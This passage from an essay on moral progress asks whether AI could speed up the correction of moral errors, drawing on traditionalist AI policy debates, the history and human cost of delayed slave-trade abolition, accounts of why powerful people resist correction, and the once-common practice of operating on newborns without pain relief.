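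Littlejohn explains why laws often can't undo such changes later. A new technology changes people's habits and skills, and other people's choices then come to depend on it. Many parents, for example, oppose school phone bans because they are used to reaching their children at any time. The companies that provide the technology also gain enough money and influence to resist regulation. He compares regulating this late to letting small children drink and then trying to lock the liquor cabinet when they are 15.

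The policy adviser Littlejohn criticises wanted to let AI spread, see what went wrong and then pass laws, and described this as the cautious approach of a follower of Burke. Littlejohn thinks Burke's principles support the opposite approach. In his view, people have already learned a good deal from past experience about children and temptation, so innovators should have to show that a product is safe before it spreads. A traditionalist can therefore want slow change in norms and quick action against a technology that would change them. Littlejohn notes that quick action is hard to arrange, because the American founders deliberately made Congress slow, and rapid change shifts power to the president.

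*A Conservative Approach to AGI*, published in the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine The American Mind, applies similar ideas to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at any task. It argues that larger bodies should do only what smaller ones can't, and that American states should be free to try out their own AI policies, which is local trial in Burke's sense. But it makes an exception for risks to human survival, which it says require national and international coordination, and it leaves open the possibility of not building some capabilities at all. The exception is sensible because a trial in one state protects the others only if the harm from a failure stays in that state.

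Some AI alignment researchers with conservative views object to moral agreement as a goal. They argue that conflict between values is a permanent and valuable part of human life, and that an AI which tried to settle every disagreement or remove every painful restriction would destroy much of what gives life meaning. They would rather have AI help communities keep their norms and manage their quarrels. They would also use veto points and laws that expire to keep changes reversible.

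Critics of this view doubt that communities could keep their norms. If a community that drops its restrictions becomes much richer and more powerful than its neighbours, the neighbours may have to drop theirs too. The conservative researchers share the fear that AI is pushing communities towards this outcome, and say they do not yet have a full plan for preventing it.

Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, share Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubt that better reasoning would lead everyone to the same values. Their title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly. If he was right, the idea of an error detector is misleading wherever people differ in their basic values.

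### What survival proves

Slavery is the hardest case for traditionalists because it survived for thousands of years. If long survival shows that a norm contains hidden wisdom, there was a stronger case for slavery than for almost any institution that replaced it. The obvious explanation is that slavery lasted because it served people with the power to keep it.

In Hayek's account, a practice spreads if the groups that follow it gain population and wealth. But a group can grow rich by working other people to death. *Hayek on Customs, Laws, and Ethics* makes the general point that a norm's contribution to a society's success does not prove that the norm is morally good. Hayek himself did not hold that every evolved institution was desirable. A follower of Hayek might add that free societies eventually became richer than slave societies. Even if so, nobody should want to rely on a process that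 took thousands of years to remove slavery.

Burke's own test has a similar gap. He wrote that people judge old institutions by their effects, and that if "the people are happy, united, wealthy, and powerful", they presume the rest is sound. A slaveholding society could pass this test if nobody counted the slaves among the people. Delay gives harm time to appear, but the harm gets corrected only if those in charge care about the people it affects. Slow trial is therefore much better at catching a reform that hurts influential people than at catching an old norm that hurts people without influence.

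Smyth sets out the resulting dilemma for any political theory based on preserving established institutions. The theory can protect all of them, including the cruel ones, a position hardly anyone holds, or it can exclude the bad ones, in which case it needs some other standard to identify them. Smyth concludes that nobody is conservative at the most basic level, though he accepts that people can have real reasons to preserve an institution simply because it is theirs. For the dispute about AI, this means traditionalists also need a way to detect moral errors and can't object to looking for them.

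Burke's record suggests how traditionalists might respond. He condemned the slave trade and supported William Wilberforce's campaign against it in Parliament. Around 1780 he had drafted a code to regulate the trade and the treatment of slaves in the colonies, with the aim of ending both gradually. The code provided for religious instruction, protected marriages, and let some slaves buy their freedom. So the best-known defender of inherited institutions did not think slavery's age excused it. Traditionalists can add that plantation slavery in the Americas was fairly new, so a presumption in favour of old norms should have counted against it.

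This reply answers the charge that Burke defended slavery because it was old, but it gives less support to slowness as a filter. Burke judged slavery by standards of justice and humanity he already held, without waiting for time to finish testing it. This fits his claim in the *Reflections* that "no discoveries are to be made, in morality". On that view, an AI tool could only show people where a practice broke principles they already had. Burke's caution concerned how to end slavery, and Parliament never enacted his code. Whether gradual emancipation was wiser than immediate emancipation is a separate dispute, and any delay harmed the people who remained enslaved.

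## What the delay in abolishing slavery cost

Historians can estimate how many people the delay harmed because merchants and port officials kept records of the Atlantic slave trade. It is harder to say how long the delay lasted, because people condemned slavery many centuries before any government abolished it, and most of these condemnations changed very little at the time.

### Early arguments against slavery

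Around 380, Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, preached on a Bible passage in which a rich man boasts of buying slaves. *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery* (Pearse, 2019) reproduces the sermon in English. Gregory argued that God had given people authority over animals but not over each other. He also thought that no buyer could pay a fair price for a person, because the whole world was worth less than one human soul. He asked, "How many obols did you reckon the equivalent of the likeness of God?" An obol was a small Greek coin. He said that owner and slave breathe the same air, fall ill in the same way, and turn to dust when they die.

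Hart (2009), in *The ‘Whole Humanity’*, knows of no other surviving ancient text that condemns slavery as fiercely as Gregory of Nyssa's sermon. But Huffmaster (2019), in *Slavery as a Foil*, points out that Gregory did not call for abolition or tell his listeners to free their slaves. Huffmaster thinks he was mainly using slavery to make a point about God's authority and human pride, in a sermon that went on to attack gold, moneylending and wine. Other church leaders did not follow him. His brother Basil owned slaves and thought slavery was good for them, and Augustine considered it a just punishment for sin.

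Thirteen centuries later, on 6 March 1684, Lourenço da Silva de Mendonça, a prince from the kingdom of Ndongo in present-day Angola, presented a case at the Vatican against the nations involved in the slave trade, including the Vatican itself. The Portuguese had crushed his uncle's rebellion against a yearly tribute of slaves and deported the family to Brazil, where Mendonça saw how slave owners treated other Angolans. Nafafé (2022), in *Introduction*, argues that Mendonça wanted the complete abolition of the Atlantic slave trade, and that Africans therefore began the legal debate a century before the British campaign.

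According to *No Brazil without Angola*, a review of Nafafé's book in the London Review of Books, the Vatican department for overseas matters accepted Mendonça's argument and sent letters instructing Spain and Portugal to stop the abuses of slavery. Later that year Portugal passed a law that limited the length of slave voyages and made it harder for captains to under-report how many captives they carried. Nafafé sees this law as a response to the case. But the law only regulated the trade, and Portugal did not abolish slavery in its colonies until 1869.

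In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their fellow Quakers, a Protestant group known for pacifism, to stop buying and keeping slaves. The US National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* gives the text. The four men appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they wish to be treated, and reminded their readers of their own fear of capture by Turkish ships at sea. They also asked whether slaves had as much right to fight for their freedom as owners had to keep them. The local meeting found the matter "so weighty" that it passed the petition to a regional meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting voted not to take a stand.

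Fifty years later, in 1738, the Quaker Benjamin Lay confronted the same yearly meeting by running a sword through a hollow book filled with red juice. From the 1750s, Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, published pamphlets against slavery that drew on travellers' accounts of Africa. In 1776, 88 years after the Germantown petition, the yearly meeting barred its members from owning slaves. In England, the judge Lord Mansfield had ruled in 1772 that a master could not forcibly ship James Somerset, an enslaved man, out of the country. The ruling did not stop the slave trade or end slavery in the colonies.

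### When the trade and slavery ended

Most governments banned the trade in slaves before they banned slavery. Denmark was the first European country to ban the trade, with an edict of 1792 that took effect in 1803 (McCarthy, *Historians, Activists and Britain's Slave Trade Abolition Debate*, 2022). Britain banned its own trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to abolish slavery in its colonies. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, after the Civil War. Slavery ended in Cuba in 1886 and in Brazil in 1888 (SlaveVoyages, *Glossary*).

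Banning the slave trade did not always end it. Under a treaty with Britain, Brazil's slave trade became illegal in March 1830. Merchants rushed to ship people before the deadline, and the trade to Brazil reached its height in 1828 and 1829. Denmark gave ten years' notice of its ban, and its ships also took more people from Africa in that decade than ever before. In 1831 Brazil passed a law to enforce its ban, but the law had little effect, and the trade went on for about another twenty years. France abolished its slave trade in 1794 but later restored it.

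### How many people the delay affected

The best figures come from SlaveVoyages, a database in which historians have collected records of about 36,000 slave voyages. SlaveVoyages (2008) estimates that 12.52 million people left Africa on slave ships and about 10.7 million landed. The difference is 1.8 million people, or about one in seven of those who boarded, and most of them died at sea. The database has at least some record of about 85 per cent of the voyages that took captives on board, and its compilers infer the rest. They also estimate many of the numbers, because only 8,285 voyages have a record of how many people boarded.

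Most of the captives crossed the Atlantic late in the trade's history, after people had made the main moral arguments against it. The table lists the 25-year totals from SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* alongside the latest of those arguments at each date.

| Counting from | Latest argument before then | People still to be shipped | Share of all captives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1701 | Mendonça (1684) and Germantown (1688) | 10.37 million | 83% |
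| 1751 | Lay (1738) | 7.81 million | 62% |
| 1776 | Somerset case (1772) | 5.88 million | 47% |
| 1801 | British parliamentary debates (1790s) | 3.87 million | 31% |

The totals also give a rough estimate of how many people were taken in each year of delay. British ships took 748,612 people from Africa between 1776 and 1800, or about 30,000 a year (82 a day). This average is lower than the number in an ordinary year because the American Revolutionary War cut the whole Atlantic trade by two-thirds between 1777 and 1782. *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (Eltis 2001) gives a total of 924,500 for British ships from 1780 to 1807, or about 33,000 a year.

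### From the vote of 1792 to the Act of 1807

Britain came close to ending its slave trade much earlier. In April 1792 William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, asked the House of Commons to abolish the trade immediately. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed gradual abolition instead, and the Commons agreed by 230 to 85. Later that month it voted, by 151 to 132, to end the trade in 1796. But the House of Lords postponed the measure while it held an inquiry, which it abandoned in 1794. Parliament passed an abolition act in March 1807, and from 1 May no slave ship could legally set out.

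Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, counts over 2,000 British slave voyages from 1793 until the trade ended. They carried more than 583,000 people, or roughly 40,000 a year. In Eltis's totals for 1780 to 1807, about 7 per cent fewer people arrived than left. At that rate, about 40,000 of the 583,000 would have died on the way.

If instead the Lords had accepted the date the Commons chose, the trade would have ended about eleven years and four months earlier. At 40,000 people a year, British ships carried about 450,000 people in that time. At Eltis's lower average of 33,000, the total is about 375,000. Either figure might be a few thousand too high, because British merchants would probably have shipped more people before the deadline, as the Danes and Brazilians did.

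These numbers are now part of a public dispute in Scotland. In 2021, Edinburgh's council approved a plaque that blames Dundas for the enslavement of more than half a million Africans. Mullen calls Dundas a "great delayer" and notes that he opposed abolition again in 1796. McCarthy accepts that Dundas opposed immediate abolition but objects to blaming him alone, and repeats the objection in *Bad History* (McCarthy, 2023). The king, the admirals and many landowners also opposed abolition. The Lords rejected a narrower bill in 1794 and another abolition bill a decade later.

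The historian Tom Devine wrote in 2015 that Dundas's intervention had killed off reform for a generation, but by 2020 he thought abolition in the 1790s had been "well-nigh impossible". If his later view is right, a different Commons vote in 1792 would have saved few people or none, because the Lords would still have blocked abolition. British ships carried 583,000 people during the delay, but to claim that Dundas or anyone else could have spared them, one has to show that Parliament would otherwise have passed the law.

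In the terms used earlier, the Commons accepted in 1792 that the slave trade was a moral error, but abolition also needed the Lords' agreement. The Lords did not agree until 1807, when they voted for abolition by 100 to 34, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*.

### Whether other ships took over the trade

Even if Britain had ended its slave trade in 1796, other countries' ships might have taken some of the people that British ships later carried across the Atlantic. The SlaveVoyages estimates show how the trade changed around the time of British abolition.

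| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 748,612 | 283,959 | −464,653 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673,167 | 1,160,601 | +487,434 |
| France | 433,061 | 135,815 | −297,246 |
| Spain | 6,415 | 168,087 | +161,672 |
| United States | 67,443 | 109,545 | +42,102 |
| Netherlands, Denmark and the Baltic | 79,972 | 18,985 | −60,987 |
| All flags | 2,008,670 | 1,876,992 | −131,678 |

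British ships carried about 465,000 fewer people in the second period, while Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried about 487,000 more. The total for all flags fell by less than 7 per cent. The table can't prove that British abolition saved almost nobody, because Brazilian planters might have bought more people whatever Britain did. The French trade also shrank after enslaved people overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas, Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), so other traders may have been replacing French ships as well as British ones.

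The figures for Portugal and Brazil are also less settled than those for Britain. In 2001 Eltis put Portuguese shipments of enslaved people for 1801 to 1825 at 871,600, and the current estimate is a third higher. His British figure for 1776 to 1800 differs from the current one by only about 1 per cent.

How easily other ships could replace Britain's depended on where the captives were going. British traders sold many people to planters in foreign colonies, who could buy from someone else if the British stopped. British traders also supplied Britain's own colonies, such as Jamaica, where Parliament could forbid imports on any country's ships. McCarthy writes that banning sales to foreign colonies would have cut the British trade by almost half in the early 1790s. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* reports that in 1806 a law against supplying foreign buyers destroyed between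 two-thirds and three-quarters of the trade.

An earlier ban would have spared the people whom British ships carried, except those whom other ships would have carried instead. British ships carried about 450,000 people from 1796 to 1807. If other traders had replaced every sale to a foreign colony and none to a British one, they would have carried between half and three-quarters of these people, and the ban would have spared between about 110,000 and 225,000. The true share carried by other traders could be higher, because a shortage of labour in Jamaica would have raised the price of sugar and encouraged planters in Cuba and Brazil to buy more slaves.

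An earlier British ban might also have spared more people than British ships carried. After 1807 Britain used treaties and its navy to suppress other countries' slave trade, and its pressure helped to end Brazil's around 1850. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried about 1.3 million people between 1826 and 1850, or about 52,000 a year. If starting this campaign earlier had ended that trade three years sooner, it would have spared about 156,000 people. But Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and might not have been able to start such a campaign in 1796.

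For years, Britain's campaign did not stop the slave trade to Cuba and Brazil. *The History of the Rise*, Thomas Clarkson's account of British abolition, puts the number of people shipped there at more than 100,000 a year. The SlaveVoyages database gives a lower average, about 68,000 a year on Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian ships between 1826 and 1850. After about 1810, slave traders often sailed under another country's flag, so nobody can tell from the flags alone which countries' traders had replaced which. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that nobody can prove what would have happened without British abolition, but he thinks slavery was profitable enough to have lasted much longer without the abolitionists.

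Reformers in one country should therefore not assume that ending its slave trade would spare everyone its ships carry. This caveat applies much less to abolishing slavery itself. When Parliament freed the people enslaved in Jamaica, Brazilian planters could not enslave them instead, although they could buy other people to grow the sugar that Jamaica no longer produced.

### What the counts leave out

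Many captives died before they reached a ship, during raids or on the march to the coast, and hardly anyone recorded their deaths. Discovering Bristol's *How many people were taken from Africa?* suggests that Africa may have lost at least 20 million people to the Atlantic trade. If so, for every five people who boarded a ship, about three more were lost on land. This figure can only be a guess, but leaving these people out would mean assuming that none of them died.

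The Atlantic was also only one of several routes. *Global African Diaspora of Slave Origin* compiles estimates of about 7.4 million people taken across the Sahara between 650 and 1900, and between 3.3 and 4 million taken from the Red Sea and East African coasts. The Saharan trade grew as the Atlantic trade ended, from an estimated 7,000 people a year in the eighteenth century to 12,000 a year in the nineteenth. British abolition did not correct the error everywhere, and 1888 marks the end of slavery only in the Americas.

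The largest omission is people born into slavery. Ships under the US flag carried about 305,000 captives, less than 3 per cent of the Atlantic total. Yet the US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860, and most of this growth came from births. If the number grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 1.9 million over those 70 years, or roughly 130 million years of life spent in slavery. One more year of delay added about 700,000 years of life in slavery in 1790 and almost 4 million by 1860.

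Counting voyages is therefore a misleading way to measure the harm in the United States, where each year's delay harmed more people than the last until the Civil War, even after the slave ships stopped coming. In the trade's busiest 25 years, from 1776 to 1800, slave ships of all nations carried about 80,000 people a year, while the enslaved population of the United States alone passed a million soon after 1800.

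### When the delay began

The correction lag starts when someone first detects the moral error, and people can reasonably disagree about when that happened for slavery. Britain took more than 1,400 years to end its slave trade if we count from Gregory's sermon, or 20 years if we count from the start of the organised British campaign in 1787.

Brown gives some support for a late date. He says that before the eighteenth century, people challenged particular forms of slavery but did not try to end it everywhere. In the sixteenth century, for example, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans, but his argument was about one conquered people. Nafafé would reply that Mendonça's case was already universal, since he spoke for Africans, Native Americans, and Jews forced to convert to Christianity. Few people disputed the facts these early critics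 relied on. The Germantown Quakers needed to know only that traders had stolen people and sold them, and their readers knew it too. UK Parliament's *What happened next* asks of the trade, "If it was wrong or un-Christian in 1807, why not in 1707?"

There are signs of doubt long before Gregory. Brown observes that people don't usually defend a practice unless someone has questioned it, and Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people were slaves by nature. Roman lawyers wrote that slavery was contrary to nature but that all nations allowed it. They had noticed the problem, even if they didn't think anyone should do anything about it.

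All these dates rely on the opinions of people who were free. Enslaved people had always objected. They ran away, founded free communities such as Palmares in Brazil, and fought their captors at sea. According to the *Glossary*, captives revolted on about one voyage in ten, which would mean some 4,000 revolts over the whole Atlantic trade. People can want to escape without believing that nobody should be a slave, and some captives may have accepted slavery for their own people's enemies. But they had better evidence of the harm than any bishop or judge. If their judgement counts as detection, as it seems it should, then people detected the error as soon as slavery began.

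On that view, the entire delay of thousands of years came after detection. An AI system looking for moral errors in 1700 could have reported to Parliament that slavery did terrible harm, but millions of people already knew this from experience. It would have shortened the delay only if it had made people with power listen to those millions or given the powerful some other reason to act. Those who date detection later can see a larger role for AI, since they think nobody had yet combined scattered objections into a case against slavery everywhere. A machine that could read Gregory, Mendonça and the Germantown petition together might have made that case before 1700.

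## Whether past moral errors lasted from ignorance or from interest and power

An AI that put together the case against slavery before 1700 would have freed people sooner only if slavery persisted because people had not seen such a case. One view is that people who kept or tolerated slaves knew too little about how enslaved people lived and what they were capable of, or had never met a good argument against slavery. The other view is that they had the facts and the arguments but resisted both, because slavery made them money or because they stood to lose something by opposing it.

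The two views predict different responses to evidence. If ignorance kept slavery going, good evidence should have changed minds fairly quickly, including those of some people who profited from it. If interest did, slaveholders should have explained away any evidence, and slavery should have ended only when they lost power, stopped profiting or were paid to give it up. The views also overlap, because people who profit from a wrong have a reason to stay ignorant of it.

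### How power distorts moral reasoning

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks self-interest does much of its harm by corrupting people's reasoning. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Anderson holds that people with unaccountable power over others find it extremely hard to distinguish what they want from what is right. She thinks they bend the facts or the moral principle in ways that lighten their duties, often without noticing.

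Anderson concluded that most of the arguments white abolitionists used in the United States failed against slavery's defenders. Both sides accepted the Golden Rule, to which the Germantown Quakers had appealed, and believed that people were equal before God, but they disagreed about what followed. Asking a slaveholder to imagine himself in a slave's place did not help, because he would still suppose that slaves were unfit for freedom. He could reply that if he were that unfit, he would want a kind master.

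Many slaveholders seem to have been sincere in defending slavery. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), Anderson describes "endless volumes" claiming that slaves were happier than northern wage workers, whom employers dismissed in a recession. She answers that slaves kept escaping to the north, while no stream of free workers went south asking for a master. Anyone could see this for decades, but slaveholders kept making the claim.

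Anderson finds the same bias in people who opposed slavery. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, because he thought anything less violated their rights. He accepted that slavery violated rights too, yet his plan would have kept most slaves in slavery for decades. He imagined that if they were freed immediately, they would form mobs and take revenge, and the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson attributes these views to his privilege and his distance from enslaved people. His different position on women gives her explanation some support, but he may sincerely have expected the two reforms to have different consequences, and a traditionalist would call some of his caution prudent.

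If argument fails in this way, something else has to correct the powerful. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson proposes reducing bias and running experiments in living, which means trying out a social arrangement and seeing how people fare under it. She thinks a change of norms that comes from such learning is probably progress, and that people can say so without first assuming their present norms are right.

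Her main way of reducing bias is contention, meaning protest, escape, disobedience and revolt that stop a norm from working as usual. Contention forces powerful people to respond, since they can no longer routinely enforce their wishes, and it gives them information. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves ran away, broke tools and defended themselves against violent masters, and the authorities granted them some rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and a formal way to complain of abuse. Slaves who fought in wars made it harder to claim that black people were unfit for freedom. Black abolitionists also corrected white ones, who tended to ask for pity and protection instead of full legal and political rights.

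Emancipation was the largest of the experiments in living. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson argues that in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists would have given them because of moral argument alone. But many white observers misread the results. They blamed laziness when freed people grew food for their families and refused to work long hours on plantations, although they admired white men who wanted to be their own boss. An AI system that judged emancipation by sugar exports would have made the same mistake sooner.

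Anderson draws a very general conclusion from a small number of cases, most of them about slavery. Many countries have passed laws to protect animals and infants without resistance from the victims, so correction does not always require it. Contention can also serve a bad cause. Anderson accepts in *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014) that social movements are not progressive by nature, and she suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. This test is hard to apply when each side thinks the other is the powerful one, as in many current moral disputes.

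### Choosing not to know

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams blames what she calls affected ignorance, a choice not to know what one can and should know. For example, a mother does not ask how her son can afford the expensive gifts he brings her, or the head of a bank insists on not hearing how it makes its profits. She thinks ancient slaveholders were in a similar position. They could have seen that slavery was wrong despite their culture, she argues, because anyone who can understand a practice can imagine its absence and ask whether it is right. In 1787, Ottobah Cugoano, a former slave living in London, similarly described the slave traders of his own time as deceiving themselves for profit.

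Benson replies in *Culture and Responsibility* (2001) that this does not fit everyone. Aristotle had every reason not to examine slavery, but he did examine it, recognised that there were objections, and still defended it. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle could not see the truth as that he refused to. An aristocrat never worked beside slaves, and slavery gave them few chances to show him what they could do. Oppressive practices often last partly because they hide the evidence against them in this way.

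Benson's other example is a Greek slave raised to think of himself as another person's equipment, who partly accepted slavery as a fact of life. It is hard to believe he chose his ignorance. The example also limits the claim that enslaved people had always detected the error, since some may not have seen slavery as something people could change.

In *Knowing Better*, Freedman takes a position between the two. She argues that much of the ignorance that benefits privileged people is motivated but not deliberate. They never decide to avoid the truth, but they would probably have found it if it had suited them. She still thinks they can be at fault if the facts were easy to know.

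These differences affect what AI could do. Aristotle might have learned from a system that could show him how well slaves reasoned, but the banker would not read its report. Still, affected ignorance is easier to keep up when the truth takes effort to find. When it took weeks to trace who made a shirt and under what conditions, a shopper could truthfully say that it was hard to know. If an AI system can answer in a minute, the shopper can still decline to ask, but the excuse is much weaker, though this may not change what people buy.

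### Why Britain turned against the slave trade

Historians have argued about the roles of interest and ideas in British abolition since 1944, when Eric Williams published *Capitalism and Slavery*. According to Wyman-McCarthy's summary in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up its slave system because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and because free-market ideas gained support after American independence. If he was right, morality played little part in abolition, and an earlier moral case would not have succeeded until profits fell.

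In the 1970s Seymour Drescher and other historians showed that the profits had not fallen. The Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century, so Britain ended its slave trade while it was still profitable. The second half of Williams's thesis, about the influence of free-market ideas, has held up better.

Drescher's finding weakens one version of the interest view, in which people give up a wrong only when it stops being profitable. It is still consistent with another version, in which people defend a wrong because they profit from it. If slavery was still profitable, merchants and planters had a strong reason to keep fighting for it, and they did. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* gives earlier examples of the strong pull of profit. The founders of several British colonies, from Providence Island in the Caribbean to Georgia, had already accepted that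 something was wrong with slavery and tried to exclude it from the start, but each time they failed.

Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, asks why people who disapproved of slavery did nothing about it for so long. By the 1780s antislavery feeling was widespread in Britain. People who learned about the slave trade were often horrified, but then went on with their lives. Brown thinks this is normal, and that people rarely act on their moral views. He also thinks people could see without any special insight that treating a person as a thing was wrong, but accepted that this was how the world worked.

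On Brown's account, the American Revolution turned private discomfort with slavery into a political issue. Before it, there was a kind of tacit agreement in the British Empire not to discuss slavery, because it benefited everyone but the slaves. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Neither accusation would have made sense unless the audience already thought slavery was blameworthy. After the war, people with quite different aims found that opposing the slave trade helped them. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, Quakers wanted to show what set them apart, and the young Thomas Clarkson wanted to make his name. Brown told 80,000 Hours that ideals were not enough, and that ending slavery had to seem useful to very important people.

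Brown does give ideas some credit, more than he did in his book on the subject. One old defence of slavery was that the slaves were captives from a just war, whose captors had spared their lives. In the mid-eighteenth century, critics attacked this story until it looked ridiculous. The defence depended partly on a factual claim about where slaves came from, so better information and argument could remove this justification for slavery, though they did not remove the profits.

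Tam thinks Anderson misdescribes the British case. In Britain, slaves could not take part in the campaign on equal terms, and black abolitionists such as Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano were a small minority in it. Tam also thinks the campaign did not teach the public that slavery was wrong, because people already knew. Anderson's example is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who by her account had no scruples about his work until abolitionists challenged the trade. Some historians think Newton had changed his mind earlier but kept quiet until 1788. Drawing on Drescher, Tam adds that British defenders of the trade seldom argued that Africans were unfit for freedom, and that they avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy.

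Tam concludes that the obstacle was a social norm rather than ignorance or interest. People went along with the slave trade because other Britons did, and because they saw prosperity and commerce as part of what Britain stood for. The abolition campaign succeeded by persuading them that the trade disgraced the nation. Bicchieri gives a similar account of female genital cutting, in which people continue the practice because they think others expect it. Tam's account explains the general public's apathy quite well, but it seems too strong for Parliament, since members who defended the trade by pointing to the money it made were surely moved at least partly by the money.

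### Revolts, reform and compensation

After 1807, ignorance did delay emancipation in one respect. Brown says that most abolitionists expected slavery to decline steadily once the slave trade had ended, but it did not. They then tried to have the colonies register their slaves so that owners could not smuggle in more, and later tried to have owners treat them less cruelly. When the owners would not cooperate, abolitionists sought gradual and finally immediate emancipation. A reliable forecast in 1807 that slavery would survive the end of the trade might have saved them years.

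By then enslaved people had ended slavery by force in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where they rose up in August 1791. French officials there declared them free in 1793, when France needed their help against Britain and Spain, and the government in Paris extended emancipation to its other colonies the next year. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control, but it lost, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. Nobody had persuaded the owners that slavery was wrong, and in 1825 France made Haiti promise 150 million francs, mainly to compensate the former owners, in return for recognising its independence.

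Haiti's slave revolt is the clearest support for Anderson's claim that the oppressed have to take part in correcting the error, but few such revolts succeeded. Brown told 80,000 Hours that owners in the Americas kept control by terror, and that a slave who disobeyed could lose an ear or an arm. He finds it extraordinary that there were any revolts at all. Contention is therefore most dangerous where people need it most, and if moral progress relies on it, the victims have to take great risks.

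Slaves in the British colonies used the law as well, and by the 1820s many were bringing complaints against overseers and owners before colonial magistrates. The case files went to London, where officials used them to criticise the slave laws and abolitionists used them to argue for emancipation. Just after Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of slaves in western Jamaica, led by the Baptist preacher Samuel Sharpe, stopped work or rebelled. Troops put the revolt down within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. After that, nobody could easily tell Parliament that the slaves were content or that keeping them in slavery would cost little.

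Before the Reform Act of June 1832, a wealthy planter could buy a seat in Parliament that represented a handful of voters. The Reform Act abolished many of these seats and gave new ones to industrial towns such as Manchester, where antislavery feeling was strong. The first Parliament elected under the new rules passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833.

The abolition act came only twenty months after the Jamaican revolt, so no one can say how much the revolt, the reform and the long campaign of petitions each contributed. The revolt made slavery harder to maintain, the reform took votes away from the people who profited from it, and none of the three involved discovering that slavery was wrong.

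Even then, the owners had enough influence to get £20 million in compensation from Parliament, about 40 per cent of what the government spent in a year. The act freed roughly 800,000 people, so the owners received about £25 for each person. The freed people received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners without pay, as "apprentices", until 1838.

Compensation suggests that someone who went to Parliament in 1800 with a perfect moral argument for ending slavery would still have had to defeat the owners or find the money to pay them. This supports the philosopher Williams's suggestion that societies should save for the cost of correcting errors they have not yet found. Compensation does not prove that the owners were insincere, since many people at the time regarded slaves as property that the state could not simply take.

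### Operations on newborn babies

Until the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, a practice that now seems almost as hard to understand but that changed much faster. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from that decade on newborns who had a common heart operation, which closes a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. In that report, 77 per cent of the babies received only muscle relaxants, or muscle relaxants with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants stop a patient from moving but do not relieve pain, so a baby who was in pain could not struggle or cry.

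In a 1987 review, Anand and Hickey listed several reasons doctors had for this. Early studies of the nervous system had suggested that newborns responded to pain by reflex, without using the higher parts of the brain. Some people argued that babies would not remember pain and so could not experience it as adults do, or that they had evolved a high pain threshold to protect them during birth. Doctors also feared that strong painkillers would kill newborns. According to *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, clinicians in the 1980s cited this risk more than any evidence that babies felt nothing.

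People who worked with babies had doubts. National Geographic's *Why it's so hard to treat pain in infants* reports that intensive care nurses approached the Canadian researcher Celeste Johnston in the early 1980s because they wanted a way to measure babies' pain. In 1986 Johnston was among the first to publish evidence that painful procedures changed babies' heart rates and oxygen levels.

The best-known evidence came a year later in the *Lancet*. *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) reported on 16 premature babies having the heart operation. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller. The researchers measured blood sugar, adrenaline and other stress hormones, and a substance in the urine that rises when the body breaks down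 muscle.

The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger stress responses and were still breaking down more muscle on the second and third days after surgery. They also had more circulatory and metabolic problems and needed more help from a ventilator. The researchers concluded that preventing the stress response "may be associated with an improved postoperative outcome". In another study, of 36 newborns having other kinds of surgery, Anand and colleagues found that adding the anaesthetic halothane also reduced stress hormones.

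The trial was very small, with sixteen babies, and stress hormone levels cannot prove that a baby feels anything. But doctors had withheld painkillers mainly because they thought the drugs were dangerous, and the babies given fentanyl did better. Even doctors who still doubted that newborns felt pain now had a medical reason to give them painkillers.

Other doctors did not welcome the work at first, and it became widely known partly because newspapers turned it into a scandal. Even so, the American Academy of Pediatrics declared that same year that there were safe ways to give newborns anaesthesia for surgery. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* credits the trials with making doctors reconsider how they anaesthetised newborns.

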